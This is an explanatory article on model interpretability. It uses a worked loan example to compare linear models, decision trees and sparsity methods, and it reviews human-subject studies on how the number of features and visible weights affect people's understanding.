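# How simplicity, number of features and linearity affect whether people can follow an AI model

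## What it means for a person to follow a model

A predictive model is a rule that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. It takes in facts about a case and returns an output, such as a price, a probability or a decision to refuse. Banks use such models to screen loan applications, hospitals to estimate which patients are likely to die, and American courts to estimate whether the police will arrest a defendant again. Researchers call a model interpretable if people can understand how it gets from the facts to the output, and a black box if they can't. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) count formulas as black boxes if they are too complicated for any human to understand or if their owners keep them secret. Publishing a secret formula lets people inspect it, but does little to help them understand it if it has a million terms.

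The models usually called interpretable are small, use few inputs, or combine their inputs by addition. How much these properties help depends on what a person is trying to do with the model, which the research literature often leaves vague. Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that many papers call a model interpretable without saying what they mean by it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy and training time of sixteen supposedly interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but did not try to score their interpretability because there is still no accepted objective measure of it.

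### One loan decision, two models

Suppose a bank decides on loans from two facts about each applicant: the debt ratio, meaning the share of income that goes on repaying debts, and the number of years in the current job. Each of these facts is a feature, which is the name for any one input that a model uses. In one version of the bank's model, a formula turns the two features into a score:

score = 2 + 0.1 × debt ratio in percent − 0.5 × years in job

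The bank refuses anyone who scores above 4. The multipliers, 0.1 and −0.5, are weights. A linear model is any model whose score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant (here 2). Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, then passes this score through an S-shaped curve to get a probability.

The other version is a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions in which each path ends in an answer, called a leaf. The first question is whether the debt ratio is above 35%. If it isn't, the answer is to approve. If it is, the second question is whether the applicant has been in the job for less than four years. If so, the answer is to refuse, and otherwise it is to approve. The longest path has two questions, so the tree has a depth of 2, and it has three leaves.

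Like a linear model, an additive model adds up one contribution per feature, but each contribution can follow a curve, called a shape function, instead of a straight line. With a shape function, the bank could make the score drop steeply over an applicant's first two years in a job and hardly at all after ten, which a single weight can't do.

An effect is monotonic if it only raises or only lowers the score as the feature grows. A higher debt ratio never helps an applicant under either version of the loan model, so its effect is monotonic in both. A shape function for age that fell until fifty and then rose would not be monotonic.

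An interaction occurs when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The tree has one, because the debt ratio makes no difference to anybody with four or more years in the job. The linear formula has none, although the bank could add one by hand, say by multiplying the two features and treating the product as a third. *Interpretable Models*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on the subject, classifies linear and logistic regression as monotonic and free of interactions unless someone adds them, whereas trees include interactions automatically and are only sometimes monotonic.

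A model is sparse if few of its parts are nonzero. If the bank had collected fifty facts about each applicant and given forty-eight of them a weight of zero, the formula above would be a sparse linear model. For trees, sparsity is usually measured by the number of leaves. Rudin and colleagues distinguish sparsity from interpretability. A model that recognised photographs from a handful of pixels would be very sparse, but that probably wouldn't help anyone follow it.

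### Four things a person may need to do

A loan officer may want to predict the model's output before seeing it. A refused applicant mostly wants to know what change would have reversed the decision. The magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes such an applicant, who wants to strengthen the next application or contest a false premise in the last one. A regulator may need to state what one feature does across all applicants. Someone also has to notice when the model is wrong, preferably before it causes losses.

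DARPA, the research agency of the US military, drew up a similar list when it planned how to evaluate its explainable AI programme. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, includes "What will it do" prediction, "How do I intervene" prediction, understanding of the overall model, and identifying errors among its measures. It lists identifying errors as "extra credit", though for a bank or a hospital this seems like a core requirement. Researchers who run experiments on people use the term "forward simulation" for a test of whether someone can predict the model's output, and "counterfactual simulation" for a test of whether they can tell how the output responds to changes.

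The two loan models are small enough for a reader to try all of this by hand, for example with an applicant who has a debt ratio of 40% and two years in the job.

**Predicting the output.** In the linear version, the debt ratio contributes 0.1 × 40 = 4 and the job contributes −0.5 × 2 = −1, so the score is 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. The bank refuses because the score is above 4. In the tree, the debt ratio of 40 is above 35 and the job value of 2 is below 4, so the bank also refuses. The tree requires two comparisons and no arithmetic here, and would require only one comparison for an applicant with a debt ratio of 30%.

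**Flipping the decision.** The linear score has to fall by 1 for the bank to approve the applicant. Dividing 1 by each weight shows that either a debt ratio ten percentage points lower (1 ÷ 0.1) or two more years in the job (1 ÷ 0.5) would have been enough, which means a debt ratio of 30% or four years in the job. Half of each change also works, since 35% and three years score exactly 4. More generally, the bank approves whenever the debt ratio is no higher than 20 plus five times the years in the job, so each extra year raises the highest acceptable debt ratio by five percentage points. Under the tree, the applicant must get down to 35% or up to four years, and getting most of the way on both is not enough.

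**Stating what one feature does.** In the linear version, one sentence can describe the effect of debt ratio: each extra point always adds 0.1 to every applicant's score. But this describes the score, and the applicant cares about the decision. For someone with two years in the job, going from 20% to 30% raises the score from 3 to 4 and doesn't change the decision, while going from 30% to 40% raises it from 4 to 5 and loses them the loan. In the tree, debt ratio has no effect for people with four or more years in the job, and for everyone else the decision depends on which side of 35% their ratio falls. This description is longer and has to mention the other feature, but it describes the decision directly.

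The two versions agree on the first case and on both of its simplest remedies, but a few more applicants show how much they differ.

| Debt ratio | Years in job | Linear score | Linear version | Tree version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 5.0 | refuse | refuse |
| 30% | 2 | 4.0 | approve | approve |
| 40% | 4 | 4.0 | approve | approve |
| 37% | 3.5 | 3.95 | approve | refuse |
| 34% | 1 | 4.9 | refuse | approve |
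| 60% | 5 | 5.5 | refuse | approve |

**Noticing when the model is wrong.** The table doesn't show which version is right about the last applicant, who spends 60% of income on debts. To decide, someone has to know how people in that position have repaid in the past, or at least why a steady job should offset that much debt. Smaller faults also take outside knowledge to notice. If a clerk types 40 where the form has 4, both models will refuse the applicant, and only a person with the form can catch the error. If an applicant left a fifteen-year post last month for a better-paid one, both models will use zero as the years in the job. A loan officer knows that tenure is used as a sign of reliable income and that it is misleading in this case.

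A readable model lets people apply such knowledge. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model of death from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might then have withheld the treatment that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not have revealed the error, because those patients would have shown the same pattern. Finding it takes some medical knowledge and a model in which the effect of asthma is visible.

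Sometimes a model's fault is a missing feature. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. If they could see the formula, they would notice the omission.

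People also change their behaviour in response to models. Lipton notes that people seeking credit can improve the debt ratio that counts towards a commercial credit rating by asking for higher credit lines while spending the same amount. Anyone who follows the model could predict that this would improve the score, but it leaves the borrower no better able to repay. A person can therefore know what would change a decision without knowing what would make the loan safer.

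### Lipton's three levels of transparency

The four tasks are about what a person does. Lipton focused instead on the model, and asked whether someone could claim to understand the whole model, its parts, or the procedure that produced it.

Simulatability is transparency of the whole model, meaning that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Both loan models meet this requirement. Lipton adds that the requirement can split into two, because a tree may grow much faster than any one path through it. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves, but no applicant has to answer more than 20 questions. A person can easily check one refusal by such a tree but can't hold the bank's whole policy in their head.

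Decomposability is transparency of a model's parts, which means that each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a medical tree might be "diastolic blood pressure over 150". This requires features that mean something to people. If the bank replaced years in job with an unnamed index that a supplier computes from forty other columns, the sum would be just as short, but nobody could say what the −0.5 weight applied to.

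Algorithmic transparency is about training. For a linear model one can prove that the fitting procedure will arrive at a unique solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet, which is some comfort to a bank that refits its model every month. Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep neural networks, models that pass their inputs through many layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum and bends the result. This level has the least to do with the four tasks. A loan officer with a refused applicant across the desk gains nothing from a proof of convergence. (Human beings, Lipton remarks, are transparent in none of these ways.)

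Lipton therefore argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves. Because people can hold only so much in mind, a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine parameters, and a person with a calculator can run it in a minute or two, while a linear model with a thousand features takes a thousand multiplications.

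But that advantage is in simulatability, so it mainly helps with predicting the output. Provided its features mean something, the thousand-feature model still has a single weight for the debt ratio, with the same meaning for every applicant. If the bank prints the score on the refusal letter, dividing the shortfall from the approval threshold by that weight gives the drop in debt ratio that would reverse the refusal. In the small network, both hidden units combine the debt ratio with tenure, so the effect of the debt ratio can differ between applicants and no single weight gives it. Unlike the large linear model, the deep tree lets a person work out one prediction quickly, but the debt ratio may appear in hundreds of branches, and finding the nearest approval means searching through other leaves.

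The comparison is also a little unfair, since a nine-number network and a thousand-feature formula would hardly be used for the same job. The magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* addresses this with a better argument. To match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs features that engineers have heavily processed by hand, whereas the network works from raw or nearly raw ones. The linear model then keeps its simple form, but its parts lose their meaning. Lipton and two co-authors had found this with clinical records, where linear models performed nearly as well as a neural network only when they used heavily hand-processed features.

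*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) changes Lipton's three levels by treating them as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions don't require this, and the bank's formula with the unnamed index is a counterexample, because it is trivial to compute but impossible to explain part by part. The paper's account of how models change as they grow is more useful. A tree is simulatable while a person can manage its size, no more than decomposable when it is too large to run through by hand, and only algorithmically transparent when it is larger still and has many complicated relations between features. The paper describes similar changes in linear and additive models. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a later set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, warns students about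 linear models with many features and interactions and about very deep trees.

Billa and colleagues apply the levels to whole families of models, labelling trees as simulatable, and linear and additive models as decomposable. They could label ordinary trees this way because they capped the depth at six questions or fewer. The label applies to those capped trees, and readers who extend it to all trees will sometimes be badly misled.

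### The chart that ranks model types

Many introductions to the subject include a chart that rates whole families of models. It plots accuracy against explainability, and the families fall along a downward slope, from deep learning (accurate but unreadable) to decision trees or linear regression (readable but less accurate). DARPA published a well-known version in August 2016. The agency's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning and decision trees as examples of the two ends.

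In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the slides that Gunning (2016) showed to prospective bidders, the chart's explainability axis is marked "notional", and Gunning and Aha still called the chart notional three years later. It isn't based on any dataset and neither axis has units, as Rudin objected. Its slope has nonetheless long been treated as fact. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, presents it as a general trend. Another review from the same year, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), reports an ongoing dispute between researchers who accept the trade-off and others who think it is uncommon in practice.

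Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, merged published versions of the chart into one order. It runs from linear regression, the most explainable and least accurate, through decision trees, support vector machines (which separate classes with the widest-margin boundary they can find) and ensembles that pool many models, to deep neural networks. The versions' close agreement is only limited support for this order, because nobody had checked it against real applications or asked the people who would use the models. When Herm and colleagues did ask users, they found a much less gradual trade-off than the chart's curve shows. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), which also put the question to people, calls the explainability part of the ranking a "folk hypothesis", which is a fair description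 until experiments have tested it.

The chart lacks details needed to test it as a claim. It gives each type of model one position, although a tree with three leaves and a tree with a million belong in different places. It also has a single axis for explainability, even though the bank's tree is quicker for predicting a decision and its formula is better for working out a compromise between less debt and more time in the job. The accuracy axis depends on which models are compared. Rudin doubts that anyone could fairly compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

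## Choosing how many features the model uses

The bank's loan formula used two features, but it could have used fifty. Each extra feature adds a term to the formula, so anyone predicting a score by hand has another multiplication to do and another chance to make a mistake. A person who gets 2% of terms wrong will do a seven-term sum without error about 87% of the time, a fourteen-term sum 75% of the time and a hundred-term sum 13% of the time. A long formula is also hard to keep in mind all at once, and researchers who want small models often cite the psychology of memory.

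### How much a person can hold in mind

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and repeated it back. They managed about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or about five one-syllable words. A word carries far more information than a binary digit, so Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of "chunks", or familiar units, and depends very little on how much information each chunk contains. People can therefore remember more by learning larger chunks. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised renaming groups of binary digits as single numbers, so that 101 became 5, and learned to repeat back about forty binary digits.

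Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the limit is lower, at about four chunks, with most estimates between three and five. This limit appears when people can't merge the items into larger chunks or supplement their memory from other sources. In a later study, *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people recalled about three chunks when the experimenters stopped them from silently repeating the list. Capacity also depends on the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can hold about eight digits or six concrete words, but only four or five colours or one or two shaded cubes.

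None of these numbers is a rule for the size of a model. Miller's seven is roughly the number of items people can recall from a list. Miller warned against treating it as the same limit as the seven or so levels of loudness or pitch that people can tell apart, and suspected that all these sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

Someone with the formula on paper can work out one term, add it to a running total and forget it, so they don't have to recall a list. They need to hold only three items in mind (the total, the current weight and the current value), whether the formula has five features or fifty. They can also look back at the paper to refresh their memory whenever they like, and Cowan's limit applies only when people can't do that. When the model is on paper, a longer formula mainly takes more time and leads to more mistakes.

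The memory limit matters again when people don't have the paper in front of them, or when the task requires several features at once. A loan officer comparing two applicants who differ on six features can't finish with one feature before looking at the next. The same is true of someone judging whether the formula makes sense as a whole, and the load is heavier still if the features interact. Chunking helps, but only if the officer knows what the features mean. An experienced officer, for example, may treat current debts, missed payments and repayments due as a single idea, ability to repay.

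### When the top features say little about the total

People often shorten a long formula by showing only the features with the largest weights. If all features share a scale and each weight is half the size of the one before, the top ten account for 99.9% of the total weight, and the reader can safely ignore the rest. But if a model has 1,000 features with equal weights, any ten of them account for only 1%.

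Suppose that each of the 1,000 features independently adds or subtracts one point with equal probability, and that the bank refuses anyone who scores above zero. Ten features typically move the score by about 3 points (the square root of 10), and the other 990 move it by about 31. Someone who predicts the decision from those ten alone will be right about 53% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss, even though every entry on the list is correct.

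Real models usually lie between these extremes. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear model to approximate a neural network that recognises types of scene in photographs. Its features are "concepts", mostly visible objects. The formula for "bedroom" has 37 of them, with weights of +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table, +1.3 for sky and so on down to −0.1 for a flower. Ignoring their signs, the weights add up to 23.2. The bed accounts for 18% of that total and the top ten concepts for 58%. None of the other 27 has a weight above 0.7, but together they add up to 9.8, more than twice the weight of the bed. A list of the top ten is useful here, but it should state that they account for only 58% of the total weight, so that readers know how much it leaves out.

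### Three ways to drop features

Instead of hiding small weights after training, the people who build a model can make it use fewer features from the start. Ordinary training chooses the weights that give the smallest average error on past cases. A popular method, the L1 penalty or "lasso", adds a charge for the size of the weights:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, b + Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here n is the number of past cases, xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in case i, and yᵢ is the outcome of case i. The model has a constant b and a weight wⱼ for each feature, and L measures how far each prediction is from the outcome. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on the weights, so raising it generally leaves fewer features in the model.

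The penalty can push weights all the way to zero because reducing a weight by a given amount lowers the penalty equally, whether the weight is large or small. In the simplest case, with squared error and uncorrelated features on the same scale, it moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.2, weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.6, 0.1 and 0. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, would shrink all three by the same proportion, so none would reach exactly zero.

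Selecting features with the L1 penalty is fast even when there are thousands of candidates. Its main drawback for a reader is that it also shrinks the weights it keeps, so the 0.6 above understates an effect of 0.8. Analysts often correct this by refitting the model on the selected features without the penalty. Before applying the penalty, they also have to put the features on a common scale, since otherwise measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change which features are kept.

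A category such as occupation causes another problem, because it usually enters a model as a dozen yes-or-no columns, and the plain penalty may keep only three of them. A grouped penalty treats all the weights for one feature as a unit, so the model keeps or drops the whole feature. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, used it in a model that adds up one readable contribution per feature and a single black-box correction for interactions between features. They also tried limiting the readable part to eight features. On a dataset about blogs with 280 features, this limit raised the error only from 0.492 to 0.503, on a scale where 1 is no better than always predicting the average. On a dataset of wine ratings, the error didn't change, but the readable part's share of the variation explained by the full model fell from 68% to 41%, because the black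 box took over much of what the removed features had contributed.

Best-subset search lets the user choose the number of features, k, directly. It looks for the set of k features that gives the smallest error. With eight candidates and a limit of two, there are 28 pairs, and a computer can try them all. With fifty candidates, there are about 2.1 million sets of five and 537 million sets of eight. Modern solvers can rule out many sets without fitting them, though hard cases still take a long time. The method doesn't shrink the weights of the chosen features, and "five features" is easier to explain to a loan officer than a value of λ. However, the best of two million sets will fit well partly by chance, especially if the data are few or noisy. In those conditions, the L1 penalty often gives better predictions because it shrinks the weights.

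Experts can also choose the features, using knowledge that isn't in the data. A credit specialist can leave out facts that the law forbids lenders to use, that applicants can easily fake or that nobody will have recorded by the time of the decision. A doctor can spot a misleading feature, such as asthma in the pneumonia records. But experts can also overlook strong predictors and keep favourites that add nothing. A sensible compromise is for experts to cut the fifty candidates to perhaps twenty that they can justify, and for an algorithm to choose among those.

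### Whether the same features come back

Readers tend to assume that the five features an algorithm picks out of fifty are the five that matter. The bank can test this by resampling. If it has records of 2,000 loans, it draws 2,000 at random with replacement, so that some loans appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. It then reruns the selection on this sample and notes which features are picked, repeating the whole process perhaps a hundred times. A feature picked 98 times is a safe choice, while one picked 50 times was in the original model largely by chance.

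Near-duplicate features are a common cause of instability. If the debt ratio and the share of income spent on card payments almost always rise and fall together, either can stand in for the other, and small differences between samples determine which one the algorithm keeps. (If it keeps both, the overlap can distort their weights.) The predictions hardly change from one sample to the next, so checking accuracy won't reveal the problem. But if the bank refits its model every month, its refusal letters may give the debt ratio as the reason in May and card payments in June, for applicants with the same finances. Both the L1 penalty and best-subset search have this weakness, while an expert's list stays the same until the expert changes it. The bank could keep only the features selected in most resamples, or ask an expert to pick one from each pair of near-duplicates and keep using it.

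In a harsher test, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a linear model with an L1 penalty to the outputs of the same neural network twice, each time using a different collection of labelled photographs, and listed the top concepts for ten randomly chosen scenes. The two lists shared only one concept for eight of the scenes and none for the other two. With one collection, the top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, and with the other they were plaything and road. Random sampling alone doesn't explain such a large difference, because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the photographs in one and 0.5% in the other. Still, a reader with only one of the lists couldn't have known how much it depended on the photographs.

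### Few features with no clear meaning

A bank can also get from fifty features to two by compressing them. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, replaces the original features with a few weighted sums of all of them. The loan formula would have only two features, "component 1" and "component 2", but each would still combine all fifty original features. To find the effect of the debt ratio, a person would have to multiply its weight in each component by that component's weight in the score and add the two results. A loan officer who sees a value of 3.7 for component 2 can't tell whether it is plausible, and an applicant wouldn't know how to change it.

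Wang and colleagues asked 57 students to rate how easy several models were to understand, from 1 to 5. Everyone rated a linear model with seven features and a model with six named contributions plus an unnamed correction from a black box, which made up 10% of the prediction. Each student also rated either a linear model with fourteen features or a version of the model with the correction in which the correction made up 40%. The model with the 10% correction scored almost as well as the seven-feature model and better than the fourteen-feature one. Ratings fell when the correction made up 40%, although the number of terms was the same, and students complained that too much of the prediction came from something they couldn't identify.

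All the differences were small, though, and the students only gave their impressions. Nobody asked them to work out a prediction, the task where seven extra terms would have hindered them most. They studied computer science, statistics and business, so they were probably more comfortable with a fourteen-term formula than most bank customers would be.

### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what people can do with models of different sizes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. The smaller version of the model had two features:

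price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The larger version kept these three numbers and added weights for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee and the distances to the subway and to a school. In a 2 × 2 design, the researchers randomly assigned people to the two-feature or the eight-feature version, with its weights either shown or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat and, on ordinary flats, the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in what people did therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

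The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a fifth group with no model. They practised on ten flats and learned what each had sold for. Then, for each of twelve new flats, the people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers chose last two flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms because the model gives bathrooms a large weight. The final flat was invented and had 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature formula values it at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the formula would value it at $816,000.

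People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, as the researchers had expected. The group that saw all eight weights was the worst of the four, behind even the people who saw no weights. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the result appeared again in their second experiment. People who see eight weights may try to do the sum, which includes terms such as 0.179 miles to the subway, and lose track, while people who see no weights can guess by comparing the flat with the practice ones.

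Predicting the model better didn't lead people to follow it more closely. On ordinary flats, people who saw the two-feature formula gave estimates that were, on average, about as far from the model's predictions as those of people with the hidden eight-feature model. Following the model would have helped, because its average error was smaller than people's own. People with any version of the model still did better than those without one. Those who saw the two-feature formula did report more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant in the second experiment.

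The most surprising result came from the invented flat, where people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the weights showed exactly where the extra $700,000 came from. The other unusual flat was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula values it at $1,190,000. For that flat, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's prediction.

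For the second experiment, the researchers divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results with 750 new participants were much the same.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they knew about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This let the researchers calculate the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the model's prediction, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight of advice didn't differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one, or when the researchers labelled the hidden model "Human Expert". This time, people who could see the model's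 weights corrected its predictions for the unusual flats about as well as everyone else. The researchers suspected that making an estimate first had led people to look carefully at each flat before they saw a formula.

The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people, using only the two-feature model. The researchers left out the step of guessing the model's prediction, because people who had just worked out a figure of $1.5 million might stay near it for that reason alone. For half of the participants, a red message next to the unusual flats pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, people who could see the model's weights again corrected it less than people who couldn't, both on the flat from the earlier experiments and on an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. With the message, both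 groups corrected it more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

The researchers conclude that visible weights seem to overload people with information, so they miss what is unusual about a flat. That is plausible for eight weights, but the gap also appeared in the fourth experiment, where the formula had only two weights and a constant. This formula may instead have drawn attention to the wrong facts. It doesn't include bedrooms, so someone checking the price against bathrooms and floor area has no reason to look at the number of bedrooms, which would have shown them that the flat was unusual. The fourth experiment can't separate these explanations, because the red message both pointed to the bedrooms and told people to adjust. Under either explanation, a bank that shows its loan officers a short formula should also flag unusual applications. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues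 suggest using a separate model to detect unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

Visible weights did help the researchers find the model's mistake. They could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the invented flat to trigger that error. They were looking for a failure and had plenty of time, while the participants were pricing a series of flats for a fixed payment of a few dollars at most. A short, visible formula may therefore be more useful to an auditor who examines the model once than to the staff who use it on every case.

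The researchers acknowledge limits to the experiments. The participants were members of the public, and the only model was a linear one for house prices. People with the two-feature version could see six features that it did not use, and may have thought it crude. The eight-feature version gave total rooms a negative weight because that feature overlaps with bedrooms and bathrooms, and some people may have thought this was a mistake.

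### Dozens of concepts and a whole vocabulary

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested larger numbers of features on 125 people, who each looked at ten photographs. Participants ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see, and a computer used the ticks to calculate a score for each of four types of scene. Another group saw example photographs for each type of scene instead of concepts, and picked a scene. The last column of the table shows how often the highest-scoring scene, or the scene picked by the group with examples, matched the network's prediction.

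| What people saw | Concepts present that they recognised | Median time per photograph | Matched the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed more of them, but the match with the network hardly changed. The match was only about 65% even with eight concepts, which is more worrying than the trend. The researchers had picked photographs for which ticking the right concepts would always give the network's answer, and the computer did all the arithmetic, so mistakes in reading the features were enough to bring the match down from 100%. A short formula can't make up for inputs that people misread, though copying a debt ratio from a loan form is easier than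 deciding whether a photograph contains a sconce.

The researchers recommend using at most 32 concepts. The main reasons for this limit are the extra time people took, the concepts they missed and their preference for shorter explanations. When participants chose between explanations of different lengths, knowing how often each matched the network, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64.

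People don't always want the shortest explanation. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked 216 people, and then another 960, to choose between two explanations for a loan decision or targeted advertisement on behalf of a fictional customer. The explanations had either three or six features. People generally preferred six, although the difference wasn't significant for refusals of small loans. The study didn't test whether six features helped people predict or change a decision.

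Bag-of-words models, which classify a text by its words and ignore their order, can easily use thousands of features. A linear one has a feature and a weight for every distinct word. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could predict the output of a linear bag-of-words model that separates genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The model's accuracy was 87.8%, compared with about 60% for people. Participants guessed the model's classification of each review. In the practice rounds, one group saw the words highlighted according to their weights after each guess, and another group saw no highlights. The group with highlights guessed correctly 54.5% of the time and the other group 53.1%. The difference was not significant, and both scores were barely above chance.

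This result provides little evidence about what people can do when they can see the weights. Participants made every guess before seeing any highlights for that review, and the test reviews had no highlights at all, so participants had to rely on whatever weights they remembered from earlier reviews. The limits on memory therefore applied in full. With the list of weights and enough patience, they could have worked out each verdict exactly.

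The same participants also edited each review to make the model less confident in its verdict, without changing the reviewer's account of the stay. The group that saw highlights lowered the model's confidence by 21.3 percentage points on average, compared with 8.0 for the group without them. On the test reviews, where neither group had highlights, the reductions were 8.9 and 5.9 points respectively. The evidence for this smaller advantage is borderline, since the paper's text reports it as significant at the 5% level but its table only at the 10% level.

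Changing a model's score is easier than predicting it, because a few words with large weights are enough to move the score, while a prediction may depend on hundreds of words with small weights. Arora and colleagues gave people highlights and the twenty strongest words for each verdict, both taken from a linear model trained to imitate a neural network. On test reviews, people with this help lowered the network's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for people without it, but they were no better at guessing its verdicts. A list of top features may therefore be enough for a refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change, even if it is too short for a loan officer who has to predict the decision.

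## Reading the weights of a linear model

In a linear model, one number gives the whole effect of a feature on the score. Under the bank's loan formula, each extra year in the job lowers the score by 0.5, whether it is the applicant's second year or twentieth, and whatever their debts. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025), which classifies interpretable models, gives the usual description of a linear model, in which each feature has a weight that quantifies its contribution.

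The weights accurately show how a linear model calculates its score. But people often want to know which feature matters most or whether debt makes people default, and they need more than the weights to answer those questions.

### Units and importance

A weight is how much the score changes per unit of the feature, so it depends on the unit. If the bank recorded the debt ratio as a fraction instead of a percentage, the weight of 0.1 would become 10. If it counted months in the job instead of years, −0.5 would become about −0.04. These changes would alter the ranking of the weights by size without affecting any decisions. In the apartment-price formula, the weight of a bathroom is 350 times that of a square foot, but going from 600 to 1,400 square feet adds $800,000 to the price, more than two extra bathrooms do.

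The usual remedy is to multiply each weight by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how much the feature typically varies between cases. If applicants' debt ratios have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and their time in the job has a standard deviation of 6 years, the rescaled weights are 1.5 and −3, so time in the job typically changes the score twice as much as debt ratio does.

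However, rescaled weights depend on who applies. At a branch where nearly everyone has a debt ratio between 30% and 35%, the debt ratio would look unimportant, even though the formula is the same. An applicant who wants to know how much debt to pay off also needs the original weight.

### Log-odds

Logistic regression adds another complication, because its weights act on the logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% chance of default means odds of 1 to 9. The model is

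ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability. Raising a feature by one unit adds its weight to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e to the power of the weight. For a weight of 0.7 the multiplier is 2.01, so each extra unit roughly doubles the odds.

| Probability before | Probability after one more unit | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
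| 10% | 18.3% | 8.3 |
| 50% | 66.8% | 16.8 |
| 90% | 94.8% | 4.8 |

The change in probability therefore depends on the applicant's starting probability, and hence on all their other features, even though the model has no interactions on the log-odds scale. Dividing the weight by four gives an upper limit on the change in probability from one extra unit of the feature, here 17.5 percentage points. People who hear that something doubles the odds often think it doubles the risk. This is nearly right when the starting risk is 1%, but it cannot be right at 50%, where doubling the risk would make default certain.

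According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. The model's features include yes-or-no columns for ranges of values, such as bands of debt ratio. Moving from one band to another changes a borrower's log-odds of default by a fixed amount, but the change in the estimated probability of default differs between borrowers.

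### Features that overlap

Suppose the bank accidentally includes the same measure of debt twice, and a single copy would have had a weight of 1. The two copies could have weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 3 and −2, or 1,000 and −999. These all give identical predictions because the two columns always hold the same value. But someone who sees 3 and −2 might conclude that one kind of debt improves an applicant's score.

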